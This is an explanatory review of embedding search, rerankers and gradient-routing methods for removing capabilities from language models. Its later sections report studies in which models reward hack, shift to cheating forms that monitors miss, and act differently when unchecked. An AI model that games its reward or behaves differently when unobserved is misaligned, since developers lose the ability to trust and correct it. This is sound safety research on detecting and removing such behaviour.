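A multi-vector search finds the document vector that best matches each query vector, then averages these best scores to score the document. Suppose a document has ten vectors, and a query with one vector scores 0.9 against one of them and 0 against the rest. The multi-vector score is 0.9, but if the encoder had averaged the ten vectors into one, the dot product would be 0.09. Multi-vector search could therefore help a developer find a long answer that contains one careless sentence.

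Jayaram (2026), in *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings*, proves that multi-vector embeddings can be more expressive than single vectors that store as many numbers. For some collections with up to p vectors per document, single vectors need at least (ε²p)^(c/ε) dimensions to match all the scores to within ε, where c is a positive constant. For small ε and large p, this is far more than the total number of coordinates in a document's p vectors. *Near-Optimal Dimension Lower Bounds for Single-Vector Embeddings of Maximum Inner Product Similarity* (2026) notes that single vectors can replace the vector sets in finite datasets, but that these vectors can be much larger than the original sets.

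More expressive scores don't guarantee better searches for hidden attributes. Abdalla and colleagues list results for LateOn, a small multi-vector model, and Gemini-2-Embedding, a much larger single-vector model. When the queries were vague recollections of passages from congressional hearings, LateOn had the right passage in its top 100 for 18.5% of them, compared with 12.6% for Gemini. When the search was for tweets with an implied political stance, LateOn found only 2.8% of the matching tweets, compared with 23.1% for Gemini. The difference in model size means this isn't a fair test of multi-vector search in general, but such a search still depends on what the individual vectors represent. If a chatbot breaks a rule that the user set ten turns earlier, the failure may not be reflected in any single token's vector.

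### Why a reranker can't recover what the search missed

A reranker reads the query and the candidate documents together, so it doesn't have to compress each document into a vector before seeing the query. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 documents in the small version of LIMIT along with the 1,000 queries, and it answered every query correctly. Reading a whole dataset for every query would be too slow, so developers usually run a fast search first and rerank only its top results.

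The reranker's final selection is a subset of what the search returned, so it can't contain more relevant items, as *LUCid* (2026) points out in its study of how assistants use a person's past conversations. A reranker can raise purity, but it can't raise recall above that of the full candidate list.

In the search of congressional hearings, most failures happened because the encoder left the right passage out of the candidates for reranking. The encoder, which Abdalla and colleagues trained, had the right passage in its top 100 for 31.1% of the queries. Reranking those 100 raised the share of queries with the right passage in the top ten from 20.9% to 29.5%, close to the maximum of 31.1%. In another run, where the right passage was always among the candidates, GPT-5.2 put it in the top ten for 95.7% of the queries.

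A longer candidate list raises the limit. The top 1,000 contained the right passage for 50.8% of the queries, but Abdalla and colleagues found that giving the reranker more candidates didn't by itself turn the extra recall into accuracy. *Reproducing Adaptive Reranking for Reasoning-Intensive IR* (2026) covers methods that follow a graph of connections between documents to find candidates the first search missed. But if the graph connects documents by topic, it may add more documents on the same topic rather than more examples of the behavior.

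Rerankers can also favor topic themselves. When Abdalla and colleagues searched for passages by the same author, a reranker that sorted by general relevance lowered the ranking score from 0.211 to 0.080, where 1 is perfect. A reranker instructed to rank by style and ignore topic scored 0.175, still below the score without reranking.

A developer interested in one behavior can sometimes skip the similarity search and have a language model check every conversation. To build their benchmark, Tchuindjo and colleagues ran a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, once over all 507,729 conversations to flag the ones with errors. Repeating this for every new query would be too expensive, but a single behavior needs only one pass. Recall then depends on how well the model detects the behavior, not on the embeddings.

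## How groups of data become separate parts of a model

Once a developer has sorted the training data into groups, gradient routing can make a model store what it learns from each group in a separate part. The developer can then delete one part and keep the rest. The method works with any grouping, so what it isolates depends heavily on who or what sorted the data.

### Masking the gradient

In ordinary training, each example can change every parameter in the model. If θⱼ is one parameter, L(x) is the model's loss on example x, and η is a small number that sets the size of each step, the update is

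θⱼ ← θⱼ − η ∂L(x)/∂θⱼ

Gradient routing adds a mask m, which depends on the example's group g(x):

θⱼ ← θⱼ − η m_{g(x),j} ∂L(x)/∂θⱼ

A mask value of 1 lets the parameter learn from the example as usual, and a value of 0 stops it from learning from that example. Suppose a medical answer produces gradients of 0.4 and 0.3 for two parameters, and the learning rate η is 0.1. Ordinary training lowers the parameters by 0.04 and 0.03. With the mask (0, 1), the first parameter stays the same and the second still falls by 0.03.

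The mask affects only learning, so the model can still use both parameters to make its prediction. Suppose the model's score for a medical fact is *c* + *a*, where both parameters start at 0 and the correct score is 1. Ordinary training raises both equally until each is 0.5, so deleting *a* leaves half the score. If the mask allows updates only to *a*, then *a* rises to 1 and *c* stays at 0, so deleting *a* removes the fact.

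Cloud and colleagues introduced gradient routing in 2024. They apply the mask to the outputs of chosen layers instead of directly to the parameters. A layer's output h becomes

m·h + (1 − m)·stop(h)

where stop(h) has the same value as h but passes no gradient back. The sum still equals h, so the prediction doesn't change, but the gradient flowing back through it is multiplied by m.

One demonstration used a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then rebuilds them. The researchers routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of those numbers and 5 to 9 to the other half. A separate decoder, trained only on the second half, could rebuild 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Normally, a network trained on only one set of digits can also rebuild the other set well.

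### Expand, route, ablate

To remove a capability from a language model, Cloud and colleagues use a procedure with three steps:

1. Expand: add new neurons, with random starting values, to chosen layers.
2. Route: train the whole model from scratch. For selected tokens in the texts to be forgotten, reduce the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, so that the new neurons do most of the learning.
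3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then fine-tune briefly on the texts to be retained to repair the damage.

The reduced learning rate can even be negative, which pushes the original neurons to get worse at predicting the selected tokens.

They tested this on a model with 28 million parameters, using children's stories that mention forests or trees as the texts to forget. They compared it with other methods, including RMU, which corrupts a finished model's internal representations of the unwanted material. With every forest story labeled, RMU raised the loss on those stories the most, but retraining on just 64 of them undid most of its effect. A model trained on filtered data was the most resistant to retraining. After a correction for its general loss of quality, expand-route-ablate did about as well as RMU after retraining, and combining the two worked better than either alone. So the procedure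 had no clear advantage when the labels were complete.

They also trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 virology tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so deletion alone did at least as much damage on general text as on biology. They then repaired the model by training it on web text, and retrained it on two of the biology texts. The remaining increases were 0.18 on biology and 0.03 on web text. The biology increase was still 0.17 when they left out the 20 routed tokens, so the model had also become worse at predicting other words in those texts.

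### Selective gradient masking

Masking a layer's outputs blocks gradients from flowing through them to earlier layers, which disturbs learning in the rest of the model. It also doesn't stop updates to the weights directly after the masked outputs, so some unwanted knowledge can end up there. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) avoid both problems by computing every gradient normally and then setting the gradients of the protected parameters to zero, as in the update rule above.

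Selective gradient masking reserves a few attention heads (which move information between tokens) and a few neurons in each layer for the unwanted domain. Each text's label determines how the model trains on it.

| Label | Parts used for the prediction | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | Whole model | Reserved part |
| Safe | All except the reserved part | All except the reserved part |
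| None | Whole model | Whole model |

Training on safe texts with the reserved part switched off prepares the model for losing it.

In their most realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another that also left out articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. At any given level of performance on general topics, the masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model. However, it needed about 5% more compute than an unfiltered model to reach the same general performance.

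Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on a mixture that included biology, until it was as good at biology as a model trained on everything. This took 13 million biology tokens after RMU, 85 million after the narrow filter, and 92 million after either the broad filter or masking. The masked model may have needed slightly more tokens than the narrowly filtered one only because its general performance was slightly worse. When they started from a narrowly filtered model with equally weak general performance, the two recovery curves converged in the later stages.

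Other researchers use these masks to study unlearning. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) applies selective gradient masking during only a fraction of the training steps, which produces models that separate biology from other knowledge to different degrees. *LACUNA* (2026) splits personal profiles into six groups and uses masks to put each group in its own 5% of the maskable parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model. Researchers can then check whether an unlearning method edits the parameters where the model should have stored each profile.

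### GRAM and the children's stories

Roland and colleagues wanted one model whose capabilities a developer could switch on or off separately for different users. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds several small modules next to the main feed-forward network in each layer, which they call the core. The layer's output is

h_out = Σᵢ sᵢ Eᵢ(h_in)

where h_in is the input, E₁ is the core and the other Eᵢ are the modules. Each switch sᵢ is 1 or 0, and the core's switch is always 1. Unlike in a standard mixture-of-experts model, no router learns where to send the text, because each text's label determines which module to use.

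Text from an unwanted domain passes through the core and the module for that domain. It always updates the module, but only sometimes updates the rest of the model. General text trains the core, sometimes with a random module switched on so that the core learns to work with modules. Without this step, switching on a module noticeably hurt the model's performance on general text.

Roland and colleagues measure performance with a compute ratio. They find the point in an ordinary model's training when its loss matched the tested model's, then divide the compute used up to that point by the compute used in the whole run. A ratio of 0.6 means the tested model is as good as the ordinary model was after 60% of its training.

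The first test used 2 million synthetic children's stories, each labeled with one of 48 topics. Roland and colleagues gave modules to the first four topics in alphabetical order: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. The other 44 topics trained the core of a model with 26 million parameters. They compared GRAM with these methods:

- Filtering trains five models from scratch, one on the core topics alone and four on the core topics plus one other.
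- Adapters start from a model trained only on the core topics, which then stays fixed while a separate adapter learns each extra topic.
- MaxEnt is a post-hoc unlearning method that makes a finished model's predictions on the unwanted topics as uncertain as possible.

The table gives average compute ratios. The last column shows the forgotten topics after a short fine-tuning run that tried to bring them back.

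| Method | Core topics | Retained topics | Forgotten topics | Forgotten, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM closely matched filtering in every column, with one training run instead of five. The ratio of 0.77 for forgotten topics is close to the 0.78 scored by a model that never saw those topics. Both ratios are this high because predicting a story about aliens mostly requires knowing ordinary English. The adapters seem to forget more, but they also did worse on the core topics, so part of that difference is because they are weaker overall. MaxEnt mostly hid the topics, since fine-tuning brought them back almost completely.

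GRAM isolated deadline stories, even though a deadline is more of a plot device than a subject and could appear in a story about almost anything. With only the alien module switched on, the ratio for deadline stories was 0.61, compared with 0.65 for the equivalent filtered model. The masks can apparently separate a feature that appears across different settings when the labels already mark it.

How strongly GRAM separates the topics depends on how often the unwanted texts update the rest of the model. The ratios were 0.88 for retained topics and 0.69 for forgotten ones when these texts never updated it, and 1.04 and 0.89 when they always did. A developer therefore has to trade performance on the retained topics against removal of the forgotten ones. The number of topics mattered less. With 20 modules instead of four, the forgotten topics still scored well below the retained ones.

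### GRAM on dual-use knowledge

Roland and colleagues then trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens from each of four specialized domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The first three are dual-use, meaning that people can use the same knowledge to help or harm. Lisp stood in for a company's private code. Each domain had its own module, a tenth as wide as the core.

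On general text, retained domains and forgotten domains, GRAM and adapters both came close to filtering. They also resisted fine-tuning on about half a million tokens from each forgotten domain, while MaxEnt again lost most of its effect. Roland and colleagues describe this fine-tuning as a limited attack and expect that someone with much more data could partly restore the knowledge even in a filtered model.

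GRAM and adapters produce closely matching results, which suggests that complete labels account for most of the effect. Filtering, GRAM and adapters use the labels at different stages of training, but all three limit which texts can train which parameters. In a smaller experiment, Roland and colleagues built GRAM's modules as adapters and the adapters as modules, and this made little difference to either method.

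GRAM's modules worked together better than adapters did. Its performance on virology stayed the same with all four modules active, while combining four adapters made the model worse in every domain. Four modules allow 2⁴ = 16 combinations, which filtering would need 16 training runs to match. But a developer still can't switch off only the dangerous part of virology.

To test whether size matters, Roland and colleagues trained seven models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and increased the general training data from about 1 billion to 99 billion tokens. They looked at the version of each model that kept virology and forgot the other three domains. GRAM and adapters stayed close to filtering at every size, using a fifth of the compute that filtering would need for all five versions. The compute ratio for forgotten domains fell as the models grew, possibly because small models mostly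 learn general language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models learn more that is specific to each domain.

This trend is encouraging but has limits. The ratio compares each model with an ordinary model of the same size, and Roland and colleagues note that the bigger models are still better at the forgotten domains than the smaller ones in absolute terms. They trained only one model per method at each of the two largest sizes, and GRAM's virology score at 5 billion parameters was unexpectedly high, which they attribute to its settings. They measured only how well the models predict text, and they don't yet know how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions. Anthropic, where two of them work, has not applied the method to its production models.

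### Letting clusters supply the groups

The methods so far require someone to name the unwanted domain before training. This is impractical for privacy, because a developer can't know in advance whose data it will have to remove. *Learn to be Unlearned* (2026), a workshop paper, uses clustering to supply the groups instead:

1. Cluster the training data into semantic groups, without labels.
2. Split the model's parameters into blocks that don't overlap.
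3. Train a small router that takes an example's cluster and selects the block that should receive the main gradient update.
4. Use all the blocks for every prediction, but mask the gradients so that different clusters mainly update different blocks.
5. To unlearn an example later, freeze the router and apply an existing unlearning method only to the block that holds the information on that example.

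Unlike GRAM, this method doesn't delete the block. The blocks are meant to keep unlearning from damaging the rest of the model. The paper reports results on TOFU, a benchmark for forgetting invented authors, and MUSE, a benchmark for forgetting news articles and books. On both, models consistently kept more of their general usefulness than with existing unlearning methods, while forgetting and the remaining privacy risk were comparable.

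These benchmarks suit semantic clustering because questions about an invented author tend to repeat the same names and biographical details, so an encoder should place them close together. The results therefore support routing by cluster for material that resembles a topic, but they provide little evidence about whether it would work for a disposition.

Suppose a dataset has ten topics, each with its own cluster and block, and 10 of the 100 answers on each topic are careless. A developer with a list of all the careless answers could still make the model unlearn them, because the last step works on individual examples. But the developer would have to edit all ten blocks, since each contains careless answers, and the routing would no longer protect any part of the model.

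Clustering is less risky when a person has already chosen what to remove. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) uses k-means on text embeddings only to divide the texts to be forgotten. It then computes an average internal vector for each cluster, which helps steer the model away from that material. If those texts were all careless answers, the clusters might split them by topic, but all of them would still be marked for removal.

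### Who draws the groups

These methods differ less in how they mask gradients than in where their groups come from.

| Method | Groups | What assigns an example to a group |
|---|---|---|
| Expand, route, ablate | Stories about forests | Keywords chosen by the researchers |
| Selective gradient masking | Biology articles | Wikipedia's topic classifier |
| GRAM, children's stories | Four of 48 topics | Topic labels supplied with the stories |
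| GRAM, specialized domains | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, Lisp | The collection or category each text came from |
| Clustered gradient routing | Semantic clusters | Similarity between texts |

Nobody in these experiments labeled the training texts one by one. But in the first four rows, people chose the domain to isolate and a rule for finding it, and they could choose another rule if the first didn't match the behavior. In the last row, the similarity measure determines the boundaries.

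Labeling data by its source takes little work, but a module can learn anything that distinguishes that source from the core data. Roland and colleagues partly guarded against this by including general scientific papers from arXiv, an online archive, in the core data. Otherwise the cybersecurity module, for instance, might have learned what arXiv papers are generally like. But their virology papers came from Europe PMC, a biomedical library that supplied none of the core data, so the virology module may also have learned some general biomedical writing.

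Similarity between texts may also be the wrong basis for dividing a model's parameters. Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025) argue in *GradientSpace* that text similarity doesn't capture how examples affect those parameters during training, so they cluster the examples' gradients instead.

### Why topic labels isolate a topic

When topic labels define the groups, all the texts on a topic are in one group, so the topic is a union of whole groups. Masking then puts whatever is special about that group into one module. In a simplified version of GRAM, for example, the core learns only from general text, with the medical module switched off. The module learns only from medical text, with the core switched on but unable to change.

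Let c be how often the core alone would do something, such as answer carelessly, and let a be the amount that the medical module adds. If training makes the model match its data, then

c = rate in the general data

a = rate in the medical data − c

Deleting the module returns the model to c. The table applies this to some invented rates.

| Behavior | General data | Medical data | Added by the module | Medical answers after deletion |
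|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a correct drug dose | 0% | 90% | 90 points | 0% |
| Answers carelessly, equally often in both | 10% | 10% | 0 points | 10% |
| Answers carelessly, more often in medicine | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 10% |

The module holds all of the model's knowledge of drug doses, because the general data contains none. The core has already learned the carelessness that medicine shares with other topics, so the module doesn't contain it. Deleting the module would therefore remove useful medical knowledge and leave the careless tendency in place. If the careless answers formed their own group, the core would see only careful answers, and that group's module would have to learn the whole tendency.

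Real networks don't divide the work this neatly. A medical module could learn careless habits specific to medicine, such as particular wrong doses, and deleting it would remove those. But Roland and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared the loss on each token before and after deleting a module. The loss rose mostly on a small number of domain-specific tokens, as one would expect if the core handles most of what the domain shares with other text.

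No published work appears to have tested whether gradient routing with embedding clusters can isolate a disposition spread across topics. Gradient routing can isolate a behavior that is labeled directly. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* uses a monitor to flag and isolate reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. So for dispositions spread across topics, the clustering is probably a bigger obstacle than the masking.

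An experiment could test this by adding careless answers to ten topics at the same rate and training three models, one with the data grouped by embedding cluster, one by the true careless labels and one at random. If the clusters follow topic, routing by cluster should remove carelessness no better than routing at random.

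## When the labels miss part of the behavior

The best objection to treating the clustering as the main obstacle is that gradient routing may not need complete labels. Once a module has learned from some examples of a behavior, further examples may mostly change that same module, even if they are unlabeled. If this worked reliably, a grouping that included only part of a behavior could still isolate nearly all of it, though this would depend heavily on which part was unlabeled.

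### Random and systematic errors

Label errors are random if every example of the behavior is equally likely to lack a label, and systematic if the chance depends on the example's topic, wording or other features. In the invented dataset of 1,000 answers, half about cooking and half about medicine, 50 answers in each half are confidently wrong. The table compares three ways to label them.

| Labels | Wrong medical answers labeled | Wrong cooking answers labeled | Good answers labeled |
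|---|---|---|---|
| A random half of the wrong answers | About 25 | About 25 | 0 |
| A detector that spots wrong answers only in medicine | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| The medical cluster | 50 | 0 | 450 |

The random labels, the detector and the cluster all have a recall of 50%. Each wrong answer that the random labels miss shares its topic with others that are labeled, but the detector and the cluster miss every wrong answer about cooking. Any grouping that follows topic makes systematic errors like these on a behavior that crosses topics.

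Filtering can't make up for either kind of error. With the random labels, the model would still train on about 25 wrong answers per topic. With the detector's labels, it would train on all of the wrong cooking answers and none of the wrong medical ones.

### Hiding labels at random

Shilov and colleagues tested the effect of random labeling errors using children's stories in two languages. They had a chatbot translate a large set of English stories into Spanish, then trained a model with 64 million parameters on both versions. Selective gradient masking reserved a small part of each layer for Spanish. The researchers hid the labels of a growing share of the Spanish stories, so these stories could update the whole model.

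Filtering lost much of its effect as soon as a few Spanish stories slipped through, while masking got worse more slowly. The masked model's English was somewhat worse, though. When 1% of the Spanish had no label, its English was about as good as the filtered model's had been 80% of the way through training. But at any given level of English, the masked model was worse at Spanish than the filtered model, as intended.

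To measure how much Spanish reached the rest of the model, Shilov and colleagues calculated how much Spanish text an ordinary model would need to become as good at Spanish as the masked model was after ablation. They divided this by the amount of unlabeled Spanish in the masked model's training data and called the result leakage. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition. With 20% of the Spanish unlabeled, the masked model trained on 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens. After ablation, it was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.007. Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabeled, and it fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

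These numbers are impressive, but Spanish is easy to isolate because almost every sentence of a Spanish story is recognizably Spanish. The labeled stories were also a random sample, so they didn't differ systematically from the unlabeled ones.

Roland and colleagues ran a similar test on GRAM with more realistic material. They trained a 400-million-parameter model on general text and the same four specialized domains as before, but removed the labels from half of the data. In GRAM, unlabeled text passed through and updated the core and all four modules. With filtering and adapters, they had to treat it as general text. The table gives compute ratios after deleting every module or adapter.

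| Method | Forgotten domains |
|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.60 |
| Filtering | 0.85 |
| Adapters | 0.85 |

GRAM isolated the four domains much better than filtering did, although its ratio on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99. Because this gap is so small, damage to the whole model from deleting the modules can't explain the better isolation.

To get this result, Roland and colleagues had to shrink each module from 10% of the width of an ordinary feed-forward network to 1.25%. They tested only the version with all four modules deleted. They infer from the large drop in performance that the relevant module learned much more than the others, but deleting all four together can't show what each one learned. Unlabeled virology text may have partly trained the cybersecurity module, which would matter to a developer who wants to remove one of those capabilities and keep the other. Roland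 and colleagues list non-random label errors as a question for future research.

### How absorption could work

Both groups explain their results by absorption, an idea that Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024. It has three steps:

1. Training on labeled examples creates features in the module that are useful for a broader task.
2. Those features also contribute to predictions on related examples that have no label, which makes the errors on them smaller.
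3. Smaller errors produce smaller updates, so the rest of the model doesn't learn the same features.

The earlier example of a medical fact shows how this could happen. The core's *c* and the module's *a* start at 0, and training makes them add up to 1. A labeled example raises only *a*, while an unlabeled one raises both equally. If half of the examples have labels and the two kinds are evenly mixed, *a* rises twice as fast as *c*. Training ends with *a* at 2/3 and *c* at 1/3, so deleting *a* leaves a third of the score. Filtering out the labeled examples would leave the full score, because the unlabeled half is enough to teach the fact. If the labeled examples all came first, *a* would reach 1 before any unlabeled example arrived, and *c* would stay at 0 because no error would remain.

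Real networks multiply weights across layers, which can strengthen the effect. Suppose the core and the module each contribute the product of two weights, and after some labeled examples both weights are 0.1 in the core and 0.5 in the module. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight in the pair, so an unlabeled example changes the module's weights five times as much as the core's, and the gap between them grows.

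Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption by measuring gradients. They took a model trained with complete labels, switched off the masks, and compared the size of each story's gradient with the size of the parameters it would change. Spanish stories mostly changed the part reserved for Spanish. But the rest of the model received updates of similar size from Spanish and English stories, which is hard to reconcile with such low leakage. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates also matters, but they didn't test this. The measurement also doesn't show absorption happening while labels are missing, because this model had trained with complete labels.

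Better evidence for the second step comes from DEMix, which doesn't allow it. DEMix gives each domain its own expert, and a text passes through only one expert per layer. When Cloud and colleagues used it to isolate stories about forests, unlabeled forest stories went through the general expert, so the forest expert couldn't reduce the errors on them. Whenever labels were missing, removing the forest expert improved the model's predictions of forest stories. Under the same conditions, expand-route-ablate, in which all the neurons contribute to every prediction, removed more of the model's ability to predict forest stories than filtering did. DEMix and expand-route-ablate also differ in other ways, so this comparison supports absorption but doesn't prove it.

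### Narrow labels

Cloud and colleagues also tried labels that covered only one kind of example. In a model with 303 million parameters, they routed the gradients for a single token, "California", to one coordinate of the model's internal vectors. "California" was then the token most closely associated with that coordinate, but the top ten also included "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas", "Florida", "Arizona" and "Sacramento", none of which they had routed.

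These labels systematically missed all the other states, but the coordinate picked up several of them anyway. This is encouraging for a developer who wants to remove everything related to California, but less so for one who wants to keep behavior related to Oregon. What a module absorbs seems to depend on which examples the model represents in similar ways. Absorption may therefore replace the encoder's similarity measure with the model's own, which nobody chose and which could also give the most weight to topic.

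In another experiment, they trained a small agent to move around a five-by-five grid with one square they wanted it to reach and another they wanted it to avoid. The supervisor could check which square the agent had reached only in some episodes, and the agent could see which squares would be checked. Ordinary training taught the agent to avoid the unwanted square when the supervisor could check, but to head for it when that square was nearby and the supervisor couldn't check.

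Gradient routing sent what the agent learned in checked episodes to separate experts for the two squares. With 5% of squares open to checking, the agent using only the expert for the wanted square did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much checking. The method worked even though the agent could exploit the squares that weren't open to checking, though the world was very simple.

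### GRAFT and the word "indeed"

The closest test of systematic errors in language models is GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine-tuning), which Ward, Hu and colleagues introduced in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (October 2026). They trained models by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A monitor flagged some of the reward hacking but always missed certain forms.

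GRAFT adds two adapters, "retain" and "forget", to an existing model, which stays fixed. The model uses both adapters to write answers during training. Answers that the monitor flags update only the forget adapter, and all other answers update both. The developer deletes the forget adapter after training. Some of the training uses only the retain adapter, so that the model still works after the deletion.

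In one of their toy tasks, a model with 135 million parameters answers simple questions about objects. A correct answer earns 1 point. When the question is about color, the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite" each earn another 0.1. This bonus simulates a flaw in the scoring. The monitor flags "actually", "exactly" and "quite", but not "indeed".

| Answer to "What color is a banana?" | Score | Flagged |
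|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | 1.0 | No |
| A banana is actually yellow. | 1.1 | Yes |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | 1.1 | No |

Filtering discards the answer with "actually", but the one with "indeed" still scores higher than the plain answer, so training favors it. Penalizing flagged answers has the same weakness, and in this task it produced a model that consistently wrote "indeed".

GRAFT leaves the score for "actually" unchanged, so switching to "indeed" doesn't raise the model's score. The forget adapter learns from the flagged answers. If it learns to add emphatic words in general, it will also make "indeed" more likely, leaving little for the retain adapter to learn. Deleting the forget adapter then removes both words. But if the forget adapter learns only to write "actually", the retain adapter can learn "indeed", which then remains after the deletion.

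Ward and colleagues found that, across six toy tasks of this kind, models trained with filtering or penalties still hacked, almost entirely in the forms the monitor missed. Models trained with GRAFT hacked less than those trained with any other method tested. They still improved at the intended task, though often by less than with a penalty alone. In these tasks, GRAFT also used a penalty, but only on the one-fifth of answers that the retain adapter wrote alone. Dropping those answers kept hacking about as low, but performance on the intended task fell to near zero in two of the six tasks.

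Ward and colleagues adjusted the toy tasks until ordinary training settled on a high rate of the hacks that the monitor could detect. This favors GRAFT because it gives the forget adapter plenty to learn from. When they swapped which forms of hacking the monitor flagged and which it missed, GRAFT still brought hacking close to zero in two question-answering tasks, but the model hacked about 60% of the time in a task about adding numbers.

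Ward and colleagues attribute the two successes to the share of hacks that the monitor could still detect. In the addition task, the monitor normally catches about four-fifths of the untrained model's hacks, so after the swap it would catch about a fifth. But the monitor in the banana task also caught only about a fifth at the start, and GRAFT worked there. The starting share therefore can't be the whole explanation, and a developer couldn't use it to predict which blind spots are safe.

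### Larger models

Ward and colleagues next trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles that it could pass by cheating in three ways. The monitor detected one of these methods every time but never detected the other two.

| Model | Answers with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 4.7% |
| Penalty for flagged answers | About 28% |
| GRAFT without routing | About 22% |
| GRAFT | 1.6% |

The penalty eliminated the flagged form of hacking, but the model learned one of the other forms. A developer who relied on the monitor would have concluded that this model didn't hack. With both adapters on, the GRAFT model used the flagged form in up to 38% of its answers, and deleting the forget adapter removed nearly all of it. On a version of the puzzles where hacking was impossible, the remaining model also solved about 16 percentage points more than before training. When the model was trained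 without routing, both adapters learned from every answer, so deleting one wasn't enough to remove the hacking.

This doesn't show that the forget adapter can collect missed examples, because there were hardly any to collect. The flagged form already earned full reward, and the missed forms never became common during training. A developer with a fixed dataset is in a different position, because the dataset already contains the missed examples.

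Some follow-up tests suggest that the forget adapter learned more than one specific trick. On programming problems it hadn't trained on, the model with both adapters hacked 39.6% of the time, compared with 11.5% for the original model. It mostly used a method that the arithmetic puzzles didn't allow. Deleting the forget adapter reduced the rate to 9.9%. But when Ward and colleagues changed the prompt format more substantially, the extra hacking persisted in only one of five variants. What the adapter learned was therefore broader than the flagged form but still tied to tasks that looked like the training tasks.

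Their largest test did use a fixed dataset. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recordings of other models doing coding tasks. Half of the recordings contained reward hacking, but they labeled only 20% of those, so about 44% of the unlabeled recordings contained hacking. They then evaluated each model on 99 new tasks.

The GRAFT model never cheated when the prompt told it to (0 of 99). With the same prompt, the original model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data both cheated on roughly 30% of the tasks, and GRAFT without routing cheated on roughly 80%. Without that prompt, most methods cheated less than about 5% of the time, so this test couldn't distinguish them well. Ward and colleagues trained one model per method, with a single random seed. Even ignoring variation between training runs, GRAFT's result is compatible with a true cheating rate of up to about 3%.

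The 20% was chosen at random, so this test has the same kind of errors as the bilingual stories, not the blind spots of the banana task. GRAFT also beat perfect filtering, which is odd. Even if the forget adapter had absorbed every hacking example, deleting it should have left a model that cheats about as often as the perfectly filtered one. Either something besides absorption lowered the rate, or the single run was lucky.

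### Three possible mechanisms

Ward and colleagues propose three ways in which GRAFT could reduce what the retain adapter learns from missed hacks:

- Preempting exploration: the model already earns the reward through flagged hacks, so it tries fewer of the forms that the monitor misses.
- Inoculation: the forget adapter already makes missed hacks likely, so training on them produces smaller updates.
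- Absorption: the forget adapter already has features relevant to hacking, so it takes a larger share of each update.

Preempting exploration could explain the 8-billion-parameter results, but it can't explain the 32-billion-parameter ones, where the model trained on a fixed dataset and had nothing to explore. It also can't explain the toy tasks in which the model kept producing hacks that the labels missed throughout training.

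The evidence for the other two is thin. In the 32-billion-parameter test, Ward and colleagues also trained a forget adapter on the labeled hacks, then froze it while the retain adapter learned from everything else. GRAFT did better than this, which suggests that inoculation by a fixed adapter doesn't fully explain its results. They call their evidence for absorption weak. In exploratory experiments on toy tasks, gradient sizes separated the two adapters less strongly than Shilov and colleagues had found.

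GRAFT can fail if what the forget adapter learns from detected hacks doesn't generalize to undetected ones. In the *c* + *a* example, suppose the module first learns the detected cases completely, and a share t of what it learned carries over to the missed ones. An error of 1 − t then remains on the missed cases. If the core and the module each correct half of it, deleting the module leaves (1 − t)/2 of the missed behavior, which is 5% if t is 0.9 and 50% if t is 0. Nobody has a way to know t in advance, and a developer who can't detect the missed cases can't measure it afterwards.

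### From detectors to clusters

None of these experiments used embedding clusters, which have a more serious problem than missed examples. In the table of 1,000 answers, the medical cluster's labels contain no information about carelessness, because 10% of answers are wrong both inside and outside the cluster. The medical detector labels only wrong answers, and about 5% of the answers it leaves unlabeled are wrong, so its labels contain information about carelessness even though it misses some examples.

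A module trained on the medical cluster would specialize in medicine, so it would absorb unlabeled medical text rather than wrong answers about cooking. Stronger absorption would isolate medicine more thoroughly, which is not the intended behavior.

GRAFT is more relevant when a cluster is nearly pure but incomplete. For instance, a cluster might contain almost only flattering replies to students, with flattering replies to managers scattered elsewhere. Routing that cluster to a module might also capture the replies to managers. But the two kinds of flattery may have less in common than "indeed" and "actually", which are nearly interchangeable in a sentence. Ward and colleagues also used simple rules as monitors and chose tasks where penalties were known to backfire, so their results don't show how often routing would capture what real monitors miss.

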